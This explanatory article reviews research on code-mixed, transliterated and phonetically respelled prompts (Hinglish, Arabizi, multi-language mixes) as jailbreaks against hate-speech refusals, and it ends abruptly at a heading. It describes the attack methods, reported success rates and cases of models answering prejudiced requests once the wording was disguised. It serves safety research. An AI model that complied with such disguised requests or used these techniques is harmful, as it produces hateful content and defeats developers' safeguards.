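# Code-mixed and transliterated prompts as a way around hate-speech refusals

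## What are code-mixed and transliterated prompts, and what is a hate-speech refusal?

A code-mixed prompt is a request to a chat model written in two or more languages, often within one sentence. A transliterated prompt spells one language in the letters of another, such as Hindi or Arabic typed in English letters. Many people write in these ways every day, including to chatbots. Safety researchers became interested because models that refuse a hateful request in plain English sometimes comply when it is mixed with another language or respelled. Deliberately trying to draw harmful output from a model is called red-teaming, and an input that gets past a model's refusals is called a jailbreak.

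### One sentence, several ways to write it

*Challenges and Considerations with Code-Mixed NLP for Multilingual Societies* (Srivastava and Singh, 2021) gives a harmless sentence in English, romanized Hindi and Hinglish, the everyday mixture of Hindi and English. The two Devanagari lines below are the same words in Hindi's own script.

| Form | The sentence |
|---|---|
| English | We have a fully autonomous vehicle. |
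| Hindi in Devanagari | हमारे पास पूरी तरह से स्वायत्त वाहन है |
| Romanized Hindi | hamaare paas poori tarah se svaayatt vaahan hai |
| Mixed-script text | हमारे पास fully autonomous वाहन है |
| Hinglish | Hamare paas fully autonomous vaahan hai |

Romanization means writing a language in Latin letters when its standard script is different. It changes the script of the Hindi but not the vocabulary or grammar. Hinglish also replaces the formal Hindi words for "fully autonomous" with an English phrase, but it keeps the Hindi sentence structure, with the verb "hai" at the end. In mixed-script text, each language keeps its own letters, so a reader or a program can easily see where one stops and the other starts. When Hinglish is written entirely in Latin letters, the script doesn't show where the languages switch.

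A single Hindi word can have several Latin spellings in use. The first word of the sentence is "hamaare" in one line and "Hamare" in another, and neither is a mistake. *Ceasing hate with MoH* (2021), a study of hate-speech detection in Hinglish, points out that Devanagari has 33 consonants and 13 vowels, while the Latin alphabet has 21 and 5. Writers make up for the missing letters in different ways.

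Phonetic respelling misspells a word but keeps its sound, without changing the script or language. *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs* (Aswal and Jaiswal, 2025) gives the example of "dezain" for "design", the sort of spelling that English speakers in non-Anglophone countries produce by ear. Respelled English words often appear in Hinglish sentences, and the paper's own tests combine respelling with code-mixing, so researchers have to test the two separately to tell which one affected the model.

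Arabic has an informal Latin spelling, known as Arabizi or chatspeak, that often uses digits for sounds English lacks. *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi* (Al Ghanim, Almohaimeed and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "9ba7" for "morning". The paper distinguishes Arabizi from a more scholarly transliteration with accented letters, which spells the same word "ṣbāḥ" and mostly serves people learning or transcribing the language.

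Studies define "code-switching" and "code-mixing" differently. Aswal and Jaiswal use "code-switching" only for text in which both languages keep their original scripts, and "code-mixing" for text in a single main script. Srivastava and Singh treat the two words as synonyms. In an older usage, found in *Complexity Metric for Code-Mixed Social Media Text* (2017), code-switching happens between sentences and code-mixing within one, whatever the script. A reader can safely treat the words as synonyms unless a study separates them, but two experiments on "code-switching" may have used quite different text, so it is worth checking the test inputs before comparing results.

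### Who writes this way, and why

On platforms like Twitter, people write Hinglish mostly in Latin letters, according to *Code-Mix Sentiment Analysis on Hinglish Tweets* (2026). Figures are available only for narrower settings. In a collection of patients' WhatsApp messages, 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of those in Telugu, a language of southern India, were romanized, according to 2025 work by Khullar and colleagues cited in *The Invisible Gap* (2026).

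The collection appears to be the one that *Script Gap* (2025) describes, with about 133,000 conversations in English, Nepali and five Indian languages between a maternal-health organisation and mothers, pregnant women and caregivers. The 83% therefore applies to people typing to one health service, and formal letters or news sites would surely look different. The setting is still useful here because these people were typing questions into a chat window in their own words, which is close to what users of a chat model do.

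Srivastava and Singh cite a larger number, from a 2004 projection that put the world's Hinglish speakers above 350 million and said they would soon outnumber native speakers of English. That projection is more than twenty years old and concerned speech.

People write this way for ordinary reasons. Hindi and Bengali speakers often prefer Latin letters because they are easier to type on a regular keyboard, according to *Complexity Metric for Code-Mixed Social Media Text*. Al Ghanim and colleagues give the same reason for young Arabic speakers and add that some have little skill in writing Arabic script. *Towards Sub-Word Level Compositions for Sentiment Analysis of Hindi-English Code Mixed Text* (2016) observes that mixing also gives speakers more phrases to choose from. A study of Hinglish on X, reported by Lokmat Times, attributed its growth to the wish for a broader audience and for relatability,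 and found the heaviest mixing in political posts.

Some bilingual people mix scripts as well as languages. *Understanding Script-Mixing*, by Srivastava, Bali and Choudhury, studied Hindi-English bilinguals who do this on Twitter and noted that most earlier work had looked only at single-script text.

Code-mixed and transliterated prompts can also contain ordinary texting spellings, such as "btwn" for "between" and "plzz" for "please". This writing is normal, though it looks odd to people raised on edited English. A safety system that treated unusual spelling as a warning sign would flag many harmless questions, such as those about newborn babies.

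### What developers count as hate speech

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all forbid hateful uses of their models, in different words. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits inciting, facilitating or promoting "hateful behavior". It also prohibits discrimination on the basis of protected attributes, including race, ethnicity, religion, national origin, gender, sexual orientation, caste and disability. Caste matters a good deal for Hindi and Hinglish. An earlier version of the policy did not name caste, although its list was open-ended.

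Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans "hatred or hate speech" but defines neither. Google's *Content and Abuse Program Policy* does give a definition: content that promotes or condones violence, discrimination or disparagement against people on the basis of traits such as race or religion, or whose primary purpose is to incite hatred against them. But that policy governs what people post on a forum for AI developers, not what a model writes. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026; version effective 20 November 2026) prohibit threats, intimidation, harassment and "hate-based violence", but do not contain the phrase "hate speech".

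Usage policies tell customers what they may do, while OpenAI's Model Spec is the most explicit text on what a model should write. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls it the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) rules out hateful content that targets protected groups, including slurs, insults and "any language that demeans or dehumanizes". This wording is the closest to what refusal studies measure, since they test what models write.

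Rudeness alone is not hate speech. *Ceasing hate with MoH* labels profanity and hate speech separately, because a demand that some nationality go back where it came from need not contain a swear word. Other research is less careful with the distinction. Srivastava and Singh define hate speech as disparagement based on characteristics such as race, gender or religion, yet their example of Hinglish hate speech is an insult to politicians, who are not a group of that kind. Anyone reading a figure for "hate speech" should therefore check what the researchers counted.

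Requests for hate speech also differ in what they ask for. Some seek slurs or taunts, where the abusive words themselves are the harm. In one of OpenAI's sample cases, a user wants new material for taunting a gay schoolmate. Other requests seek prejudiced claims about a group, such as reasons to put the members of a religion into camps, and the answer could be calm, grammatical and free of abusive vocabulary. A user may also want advice on spreading hatred, such as whom to approach and how to make the message memorable. OpenAI's nearest sample is a request for a pamphlet to draw young people into ISIS, which the Model Spec classifies as violent extremism. Such advice might read like a marketing plan. A model could refuse to print a slur and still help with the campaign, so success with one kind of request is weak evidence of success with the others.

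All of these differ from requests that handle hateful words for a legitimate purpose. A teacher who finds a nasty Hinglish message in a class chat may ask a chat model what it means, and under OpenAI's Model Spec the model should help. OpenAI allows models to translate, summarize and classify text that the user supplies, provided they add no new hateful material, on the reasoning that the user already has the text and a translation adds little harm. Under the Model Spec, a model may also quote propaganda to explain why it is harmful, if it clearly marks the quotation as propaganda. Google says it may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. A hateful word in the request or the answer therefore does not by itself show that anything has gone wrong.

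### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, which it reads as tokens (words or pieces of words) and which includes plenty of informal and misspelled messages. This stage does not teach the model to refuse requests. Developers do that afterwards, in safety training. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare candidate answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they preferred. For a request to write hateful text, the preferred answer is a refusal. Developers also write down the principles they want their models to follow. *SpecEval* (2025) recounts that Anthropic trains its Claude models against a "constitution" of behavioural principles, while OpenAI maintains its specification. The model learns a tendency to refuse rather than a list of forbidden requests,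 so researchers have to test whether that tendency extends to requests that look unlike anything in safety training. Some services add a toxicity filter, a separate classifier that checks requests or responses, so a blocked answer may come from the filter rather than the model.

Al Ghanim and colleagues distinguish direct refusals, such as "sorry but I can't", from what they call advice, where the model warns that the request is illegal or redirects it to something better. In one of their cases, a model was asked for an article promoting violence against a group and wrote one about peace instead.

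### Three rates from the same ten responses

Researchers summarise such tests with three rates. The attack success rate is the share of responses to harmful requests that a human or automated judge labels harmful. The refusal rate is the share of responses that contain a refusal. The comprehension rate, which some studies call relevance, is the share of responses showing that the model understood the request.

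When a model doesn't refuse a prompt, the attack has not always succeeded. Al Ghanim and colleagues read their outputs one by one and found that some only translated the request, while others misunderstood it. One answer to a question about making a bomb, for example, gave instructions concerning an Egyptian desert called "the bomb". The researchers therefore sorted every response into one of five types, two of refusal and three of non-refusal, and counted only the unsafe type as a successful attack.

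Suppose, then, that a tester sends ten hateful requests in Hinglish and gets the following (the numbers are invented).

| What the model does | Responses | Harmful | Contains a refusal | Understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses, and stops there | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Refuses, then writes the hateful text anyway | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Writes the hateful text | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Translates the request into English and stops | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
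| Answers some other question | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 3 | 5 | 8 |

The attack success rate is 30%, the refusal rate 50% and the comprehension rate 80%. The first two do not add up to 100% because three responses were neither refusals nor harmful, and one was both. OpenAI's examples of bad behaviour include a response that is similarly both, which disowns extremist views and then supplies a recruiting pamphlet.

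Comprehension is the slipperiest of the three. The table credits the model with understanding every request it refused, which is generous, since a model might refuse on the strength of one alarming word. Aswal and Jaiswal avoid the problem by leaving refusals out. Their automated judge labels each response relevant, irrelevant or a refusal, and they compute

relevance rate = relevant ÷ (relevant + irrelevant).

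Six responses remain after excluding the four plain refusals above. If the judge rates the half-hearted refusal, the two hateful texts and the translation as relevant, the rate is 4 out of 6, or 67%. If the judge does not count a bare translation as an answer, the rate falls to 50%, even though the model's behaviour is the same. Comprehension figures from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies counted in the same way.

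Attack success rates can also mislead anyone interested in hate speech. Al Ghanim and colleagues took their 520 requests from AdvBench, a standard test set that covers discrimination along with profanity, misinformation, cybercrime and dangerous advice. Aswal and Jaiswal drew their 460 text requests from 23 categories of harm. The overall rates in both studies pool all these categories, so a model could refuse every hateful request in AdvBench and still have a high attack success rate because it answered requests about computer crime.

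## Does a request spread over many languages draw out more hateful text?

The evidence specific to hate speech comes from a single model. In *Code-Switching Red-Teaming* (2025; preprint 2024), Yoo, Yang and Lee rewrote 315 harmful English requests, each as a sentence mixing about eight languages on average. They sent both versions to chat models and sorted the requests into six categories of harm. The category results are for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and three of the six are below.

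| Category | Attack success in English | Attack success with mixed languages | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.00% | 7.63% | 7.63 |
| Bias | 1.96% | 17.06% | 15.10 |
| Violent crime | 18.52% | 32.13% | 13.61 |

The model refused every request for hate speech in English, but it complied with some when the requests mixed languages. Even then, hate speech had the lowest success rate of the six categories. A request about violent crime in plain English was more than twice as likely to succeed as a hate speech request that mixed eight languages.

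The bias row also matters because bias and hate speech are hard to separate. The paper's sample request for hate speech asks for offensive jokes about a nationality, while its sample for bias asks for a program that rates people's attractiveness by gender and race. GPT-3.5 Turbo helped with bias requests about twice as often. This fits the earlier point that refusing a calm, prejudiced answer is different from refusing a string of insults, although results from one model are weak support.

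The 7.63% figure for hate speech is an average harm score, not the share of replies that were hateful. An automated judge, GPT-4o (another OpenAI model), scored every response from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful), and each percentage is the average of those scores. In the bias row, 17.06% of 51 replies is 8.7, which is only possible if some replies received partial scores. The hate-speech figure could therefore come from a few openly hateful replies or from a larger number of mild ones. It would equal about four fully harmful replies in a category of 50 requests, or about eight in a category of 100.

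### Where the requests came from

Yoo and colleagues took their requests from MultiJail, a test set that Deng, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023). It draws on 300 opening lines from Anthropic's red-teaming conversations and 15 prompts from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. Native speakers translated all 315 into Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The set has no Hindi or Urdu, so none of the results in this section concern Hinglish.

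GPT-4o then combined the ten parallel versions of each request into one sentence. Each language kept its own script, so the text mixes scripts and contains no transliteration. GPT-4o was instructed to respect the grammar of each language, but the published samples look more like word-by-word substitution. One sample has "my" in English immediately followed by "my" in Chinese.

Sometimes the meaning of a request changed as well. In a sample request about obtaining a poison, the English original says the user intends suicide, but the mixed version does not. If a model refused the first and answered the second, the mix of languages would not be the only cause, because the second request is also less alarming. It is unclear how often this happened across the 315 requests, so the gap between English and mixed requests is better treated as an upper estimate of the effect of mixing languages.

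The English baseline is also uncertain. Deng and colleagues sent the same 315 English requests to a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that 0.63% of the responses were unsafe. Yoo and colleagues measured 15.43% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 25 times as much. The two teams used different versions of the model and different judges. Deng and colleagues had GPT-4 label each response safe, unsafe or invalid, with no partial scores. Whatever the cause of the gap, rates from the two studies should not be compared with each other. The hate-speech comparison is less affected, because both of its figures come from the same study and the English one is zero.

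### The pooled rates for six models

Yoo and colleagues tested ten models. The figures below cover six of them and combine hate speech with every other kind of harm.

| Model | Attack success rate | Refusal rate | Comprehension rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29.52% | 52.73% | 65.40% |
| GPT-4o | 26.03% | 54.18% | 67.22% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 3.18% | 67.03% | 80.25% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 33.63% | 45.08% | 78.11% |
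| Qwen 1.5 (7B) | 46.74% | 52.11% | 85.14% |
| Mistral (7B) | 43.17% | 53.85% | 70.18% |

The last three are small models from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral that anyone can download. "8B" means eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

According to the paper's abstract, mixed-language requests achieved "46.7% more attacks" than English ones. This figure does not obviously follow from the table, where the simple average attack success rate over the six models rises from about 14% in English to about 30% with mixed languages. That is a rise of 16 percentage points, or more than double, whereas a 46.7% increase on 14% would give only 20.5%. The figure matches Qwen's attack success rate of 46.74%, which may be a coincidence. The 46.7% figure understates the relative increase in the average and overstates the increase in percentage points, so the averages are safer to quote.

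According to the comprehension column, GPT-3.5 Turbo misunderstood or failed to engage with roughly a third of the mixed requests. When asked about injuring someone with a knife, it gave translations of the phrase "how to cut". The judge reasonably marks such a reply harmless, but the model had not refused anything. If the hate-speech requests caused as much confusion as the rest, part of the low 7.63% reflects poor comprehension rather than refusal. A model that understood the requests better might do worse or better, depending on whether it also recognised the harm.

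Mistral's figures in the three columns are also hard to reconcile. Its harmful and refusing shares add up to 97%, but its comprehension rate is 70%, even though the judge was instructed to count a plain refusal as understood and a harmful answer should count too. Either many replies contained both a refusal and harmful content, as one sample from the larger Llama 3 did, or the judge marked inconsistently. GPT-4o was the judge, but it also wrote the mixed requests and was one of the tested models, which adds to the doubt about its marks. One of the researchers marked 120 responses by hand and found a close correlation with GPT-4o's marks, which is some reassurance.

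In the three families that Yoo and colleagues tested at more than one size (Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 1.5), the larger models produced fewer harmful responses, refused more often and understood more of the requests. The paper calls this a scaling law, but the trend covers only two or three sizes per family. It still counts against the idea that understanding requests better simply makes a model easier to exploit.

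### More languages, and rarer ones

To test whether the number of languages mattered, Yoo and colleagues rewrote every request in each possible combination of two, four, six, eight or all ten languages. They tried the resulting 160,965 requests, which covered 511 combinations, on GPT-4o and Llama 3 (8B). Harmful responses increased with the number of languages and were most common with all ten. This result combines all kinds of harm and does not separate out hate speech.

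A second comparison kept the number of languages at six and varied which ones were used. Each combination received a score based on its languages: 0 for English, 1 for a language with plenty of text online, such as Chinese, 2 for one with a moderate amount, such as Korean, and 3 for one with little, such as Swahili. Combinations with higher scores drew more harmful responses.

The two comparisons are hard to separate. Of the 45 possible pairs, 24 include Bengali, Swahili or Javanese, the three languages with the least text, whereas every combination of eight includes at least one of them. Some of the apparent effect of using more languages could therefore come from the rarer languages. The second comparison has a similar problem, because only combinations with English can have the lowest scores, 7 and 8, and only those without it can have the highest, 14 and 15. Researchers would have to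 compare combinations with and without English at the same score to tell whether rare languages weaken refusals or English words strengthen them.

There is good evidence that using a rare language was enough by itself to make models of that period more likely to give unsafe answers. When Deng and colleagues sent whole requests in one language at a time, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unsafe answers to 2.22% in Chinese and 28.25% in Bengali. When they counted a request as successful if any of its nine translations drew an unsafe answer, the rate was 44.76%. These figures are also pooled. They show that an attacker in 2023 could get unsafe answers to many requests by using a translation service and trying one language after another, without mixing languages within a sentence.

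*Code Mixologist* (2026), a survey of research on code-mixed language models, still relies on Yoo and colleagues for the claim that prompts mixing more languages get more harmful answers. It attributes the effect to dilution, meaning that the words that would trigger a keyword filter are scattered among several languages. This is plausible for a filter that looks for particular words, but less clearly right for a chat model's own refusals, which the experiment measured. Comparing prompts by their number of languages cannot confirm it. Yoo and colleagues prefer a looser explanation, that a model's safety is tied to its ability in the languages concerned.

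### Slang, or just clearer sentences?

An attacker with only an English request would need to translate it first, so Yoo and colleagues repeated the test using a model to translate the requests and mix the languages. The pooled attack success rate fell for all six models, though for Claude 3 Sonnet only from 3.18% to 3.17%. GPT-3.5 Turbo had one of the larger drops, from 29.52% to 22.70%. The unweighted average fell from about 30% to 26%, still well above the rate for English requests.

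The researchers suppose that human translators used slang and jargon, which describe the harm indirectly, while the machine's formal, direct wording was easier for the models to catch. If that is right, it would matter a good deal for hate speech, where coded and colloquial words are common. But Deng and colleagues found a slight difference in the opposite direction when they tested whole translations of the same English requests. Machine-translated requests drew unsafe answers 11.15% of the time, and human-translated ones 10.19%. If the explanation were right, slang in the human translations should have drawn more unsafe answers there too.

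The simpler explanation may be that clearer requests are easier to recognise as harmful. With machine translation, GPT-4o's comprehension rate rose from 67.22% to 87.30% and its refusal rate rose from 54.18% to 67.34%. Qwen fits this explanation poorly, because its comprehension rate did not change while its attack success rate dropped by more than five points. Neither explanation has been tested directly, which would require the same translators to write the same requests in both slang and formal wording.

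### Why did Claude do so well?

Claude 3 Sonnet's rate of 3.18% is far below the others. Yoo and colleagues suspect contamination, meaning that the test material was in the model's training data. That is reasonable because Anthropic makes Claude and 300 of the 315 requests come from Anthropic's own data. But the results for three sizes of Claude 3, again for all harms together, complicate this explanation.

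| Form of the request | Haiku | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 2.38% | 1.27% | 1.27% |
| Chinese only | 5.11% | 6.35% | 4.16% |
| Korean only | 9.80% | 13.40% | 7.81% |
| Javanese only | 11.32% | 8.89% | 6.51% |
| Sandwich Attack | 7.87% | 7.25% | 5.93% |
| Mixed within the sentence | 9.04% | 3.18% | 3.21% |

The Sandwich Attack, which Upadhayay and Behzadan proposed in 2024, changes language between sentences instead of within them. Yoo and colleagues report that their method beat the Sandwich Attack and other multilingual attacks overall, but did worse than the Sandwich Attack on Sonnet and Opus. For all three models, a request entirely in Korean or Javanese succeeded more often than one that mixed languages.

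Contamination would explain the low English rates, but it does not obviously explain why Sonnet was four times as vulnerable to plain Korean as to the mixture, unless the English words left in the mixed requests made them familiar to the model. In the sample request for hate speech, for instance, the name of the targeted group is still in English. Repeating the experiment with requests that Anthropic had never held would settle whether familiarity was the reason. Until then, the Claude results are a clear exception to the rule that mixing many languages is the more dangerous method.

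### Nobody writes in eight languages

An attacker doesn't have to know the languages in a mixed prompt. A chat model can write the mixture, and the tested models tended to answer in English, so the attacker could read the result. The objection that no real person switches between Arabic, Korean and Swahili from one word to the next is therefore weak against the security finding.

The study by Yoo and colleagues is weak evidence about people who mix languages every day. The relevant condition for them is two languages, which produced the fewest harmful responses. Even that condition is a poor match for ordinary bilingual writing. Only 9 of the 45 pairs include English, so most of the requests combined languages such as Thai and Italian, which few people have reason to mix. The study gives no separate hate-speech rate for pairs, so the 7.63% should not be applied to someone typing in two languages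 they speak. Experiments that pair English with one other language are better evidence for that case.

The models are also old. The hate-speech figure comes only from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already OpenAI's weaker model when Yoo and colleagues tested it beside GPT-4o, and developers have since replaced all ten models in the study. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested requests that mixed English with one of 17 other languages, but on three small open models from 2024. It counted any response that was not a refusal as a success and did not report hate speech separately. *SpeechJBB* (2026) extends tests with two mixed languages to spoken requests. Updating the hate-speech result would require running the MultiJail requests on current models, reporting hate speech separately, and checking that each mixed sentence still asks for what the English one did.

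## Do refusals weaken when two languages are mixed, as in Hinglish?

Three studies have tested requests that mix English with one other language. In two, small chat models gave more harmful replies to mixed requests than to English ones, counting all kinds of harm together. The third did not report an English baseline. None gives a separate rate for hateful text. Rates for hate alone exist only for image generators, where Hinglish in ordinary spelling did not produce more harmful results overall.

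### English mixed into ten languages

Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, mixed English into Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. They used the Matrix Language Frame, a linguistic theory in which one language supplies a sentence's grammar and another supplies inserted words. The local language provided the grammar and about 60% of the content, and English provided the rest. The earlier Hinglish sentence about the autonomous vehicle has the same structure. The paper's Hindi and Bengali samples are in Latin letters, so romanization may account for some of the effect in those two languages.

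The questions came from *Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope* (2024), an earlier project by some of the same researchers on cultural insensitivity in language models. One set has 814 general questions on topics such as political corruption, extremism and violence. A smaller set has about 30 culture-specific questions for each language, for example on caste discrimination in Hindi-speaking regions. The researchers tested three small open models on both sets, and GPT-4o labelled each reply harmful or harmless. Each cell below gives the attack success rate in English, then in the mixed version.

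| Questions | Phi (4B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Mistral (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, average of ten languages | 9.19% → 67.58% | 27.84% → 49.08% | 18.24% → 72.07% |
| General, Hindi | 5.41% → 74.15% | 39.19% → 65.25% | 18.92% → 73.10% |
| General, Arabic | 5.41% → 70.00% | 32.43% → 42.24% | 16.22% → 77.10% |
| Culture-specific, average | 36.63% → 68.73% | 74.79% → 84.08% | 74.16% → 84.66% |
| Culture-specific, Hindi | 45.00% → 72.20% | 80.00% → 93.14% | 75.00% → 86.26% |
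| Culture-specific, Arabic | 30.00% → 56.21% | 77.14% → 91.12% | 70.00% → 81.10% |

The English rates differ from row to row because the English questions name the culture concerned. One sample begins "Specifically in Bengali culture".

Mixed-language prompts drew harmful answers at a higher rate than English ones in 59 of 60 comparisons, which covered ten languages, three models and two sets of questions. The exception was Phi on the Portuguese culture-specific questions, where the rate fell by about a tenth of a point. On the general questions, the increase was very large for Phi and Mistral. On the culture-specific questions, which cover topics such as caste, Llama and Mistral already gave harmful answers to about three-quarters of the English versions, so mixing had little room to raise the rate.

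The full results don't support much of a pattern by distance from English, though Banerjee and colleagues suggest that distant languages such as Arabic, Bengali and Japanese showed some of the most dramatic changes. German, a close relative of English, had the largest rise for Phi, from 8.11% to 84.32%, and the second largest for Llama. Arabic's rise for Llama was less than ten points.

### Which averages are right?

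The averages in the paper's text differ slightly from those in its table. In the text, Phi rises from 9.46% to 69.08%, Mistral rises by 56.17 points (53.83 in the table), and Llama rises by 22.57 points (21.24 in the table).

The text probably averages over eleven cultures and the table over ten, which is the most likely reason their averages differ. Each English rate for the general questions corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 74, and 11 times 74 is 814. Phi's 9.46% is 77 out of 814. *Safety Alignment of LLMs* (Mukherjee, 2025), a talk by one of the paper's researchers, presented earlier work on harmful content across 11 cultures. The table's averages match its rows, so they are the better ones to quote, though the difference doesn't affect any important conclusion.

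Each general rate for a single language is therefore based on about 74 questions. The rates for culture-specific Hindi questions in English (45%, 80% and 75%) would fit a set of only 20, in which case Llama's rise to 93.14% amounts to two or three questions. Most of the mixed-language rates do not correspond to any whole number out of 74, and the paper does not explain how it calculated them, so the decimals deserve little trust.

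GPT-4o's labels add more uncertainty. Native speakers checked a sample of the replies to mixed questions and disagreed with GPT-4o on 16.7% of the Hindi ones and 20.0% of the Bengali ones. Nobody ran the same check on the English replies. Labeling errors at those rates could explain the rise of about ten points that Llama and Mistral showed on the culture-specific questions, but could not plausibly explain a rise of more than 50 points.

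### How much of this is hate speech?

The questions span 12 social and political topics, but Banerjee and colleagues do not break down the attack success rates by topic, so there is no separate rate for hate speech.

The samples in the paper are nonetheless closer to hate speech than those in most pooled test sets. Several assume that immigrants harm the country and ask how. In one case a model declined the English question because it contained "a prejudiced and stereotypical statement", then answered the code-mixed version with a claim that immigrants pollute the environment. That answer contains no slurs, but it is the kind of calm, prejudiced claim about a group that the Model Spec's ban on demeaning language would cover.

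The definition of harm was also broad. GPT-4o judged whether a reply violated norms of "cultural respect, safety, or neutrality", which covers many replies that few people would call hateful. The paper's examples of harmful answers include a sentence about poor hygiene and parasites in slums. The results are reasonable evidence that mixing languages weakens a model's resistance to prejudiced questions, but the 67.58% for Phi is not a rate of hate speech.

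### Is it the mixing, or just the Hindi?

Banerjee and colleagues did not test the questions in plain Hindi, plain Arabic or any other single language except English, which is the most serious gap in the design. Deng and colleagues had already found that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave far more unsafe answers to requests written entirely in Bengali than to English ones. A model that handles Hindi badly would also do badly on a sentence that is 60% Hindi, so mixing itself might add nothing.

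*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) reports how often three small models gave factual answers free of made-up content. Llama 3.1 did so 86.4% of the time in English, 24.2% in Hindi and 24.4% in Hinglish. Mistral fell from 60.9% in English to under 1% in both Hindi and Hinglish. The whole drop came from switching out of English, and going from Hindi to Hinglish made almost no difference. Refusals need not follow the same pattern, since a model can give a false answer to a question that it would never refuse. But the result shows why a comparison between English and Hinglish cannot isolate the effect of mixing.

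A smaller experiment by Banerjee and colleagues gives some evidence that mixing itself matters. They translated only a few words of each general question, leaving the rest in English, and asked Mistral to answer in mixed language. When they translated the single most toxic word, attack success was 28% for Bengali and 51% for Spanish. When they translated the two most toxic words, it fell to 18% and 39%. Fully mixed questions had reached 64% and 76%, and plain English questions about 20% and 19%.

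The researchers conclude that translating highly toxic words does not harm safety. That fits the Bengali results, where the attack success rate with two words translated was no higher than in English, but not the Spanish results, where it was still twice the English rate. When they translated milder words instead, attack success averaged 64 to 65% over the ten languages, not far below the 72% for full mixing. These sentences were still mostly English, so poor Hindi or Bengali is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The prompts also asked for a mixed-language answer, which the English test did not, and that request alone might have weakened the model's refusals.

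### The same requests in English, Hinglish and respelled Hinglish

The second study, *Code-Mixed Phonetic Perturbations for Red-Teaming LLMs* (Aswal and Jaiswal, 2025), separates the effect of mixing languages from that of misspelling. It is another version of the paper that supplied the "dezain" example. Aswal and Jaiswal wrote 460 harmful requests in three forms: English, Hinglish, and Hinglish with some sensitive words respelled phonetically. They first reworded every English request as a hypothetical scenario, so the English rates do not apply to blunt requests. All three forms share that wording, so they can be compared fairly.

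The researchers sent each request to four models at six settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's word choice is, and averaged the results. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, was one of the four and also judged the replies. Gemma is a small open model from Google. This table combines the results for hate speech with those for everything else.

| Model | Attack success: English | Hinglish | Respelled Hinglish | Relevance: English | Hinglish | Respelled Hinglish |
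|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.4% | 24.8% | 49.7% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 5.9% | 34.3% | 62.8% | 99% | 98% | 95% |
| Gemma 1.1 (7B) | 24.5% | 65.0% | 54.7% | 98% | 89% | 65% |
| Mistral (7B) | 67.6% | 74.1% | 68.0% | 99% | 94% | 74% |

Hinglish in ordinary spelling raised attack success for all four models. The increase was largest for Gemma, at about 40 points, and smallest for Mistral, which already answered two-thirds of the English requests. The 95% confidence intervals for English and Hinglish do not overlap for GPT-4o-mini, Llama or Gemma. They overlap slightly for Mistral, but a paired test comparing each request with its Hinglish version still showed an increase.

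Respelling roughly doubled the rate for GPT-4o-mini and nearly doubled it for Llama, but the rate fell for Gemma and Mistral. The difference may come from how well the models understood the respelled requests. According to the relevance columns, GPT-4o-mini and Llama understood nearly all the respelled requests they did not refuse, while Gemma gave irrelevant answers to about a third and Mistral to about a quarter. Irrelevant answers seldom count as harmful. Respelling made the requests harder for Gemma and Mistral to understand, and it could do little to reduce their refusals because they already refused so few.

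The judge, GPT-4o-mini, seems adequate, with some gaps. Three volunteers labelled replies to 100 prompts in two conditions, and their labels agreed closely with the judge's (correlations of 0.87 and 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). But one condition used GPT-4o-mini's own replies in English and the other used Gemma's replies to respelled prompts, so neither covered Hinglish in ordinary spelling, the form that matters most here.

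Aswal and Jaiswal also combined the requests with four ready-made jailbreak instructions, which tell a model to ignore its rules. Llama resisted most of these, and switching to Hinglish made almost no difference when they were present. GPT-4o-mini resisted them well in English but less well in Hinglish. With one of the four, its compliance rate rose from 2% in English to 21% in Hinglish, though this was still below the 24.8% for Hinglish with no jailbreak instruction. A familiar jailbreak seems to make a request easier for these two models to refuse, whatever language the rest is in. Gemma and Mistral complied with 80% or more of the English requests under each of the four, which left little room for mixing or respelling to raise the rate.

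An attacker who knows no Hindi might still be able to produce such prompts. The researchers trained three versions of Llama 3 to do the successive rewriting steps automatically and used them on 521 requests from AdvBench. Llama 3 gave harmful replies to 46% of the rewritten requests, compared with 62.8% of the hand-written prompts. The automatic rewriting sometimes garbled words beyond recognition, but part of the difference could also come from the two sets being based on different requests.

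### One category in twenty-three

Hate speech and discrimination is one of 23 categories in the text test and accounts for 20 of the 460 requests. If a model went from refusing all 20 to answering all 20, its overall rate would rise by only 4.3 points. The large increases in the table are therefore little evidence about hate speech, where the rate could have risen or fallen. Aswal and Jaiswal give no text rate for the category.

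The researchers print one hate-speech request in full, about using drama to spread hatred. They chose it and others for closer study because Llama 3 mostly handled them safely in Hinglish (at most a third of the replies were harmful) but gave harmful answers at least half the time once they were respelled. So for at least one hateful request, ordinary Hinglish usually did not produce a harmful answer. Because the researchers selected the request for that behaviour, it cannot show how common the behaviour is. The respelled version also replaces several English words with Hindi ones, so spelling was not the only difference between the two.

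### Two languages against ten

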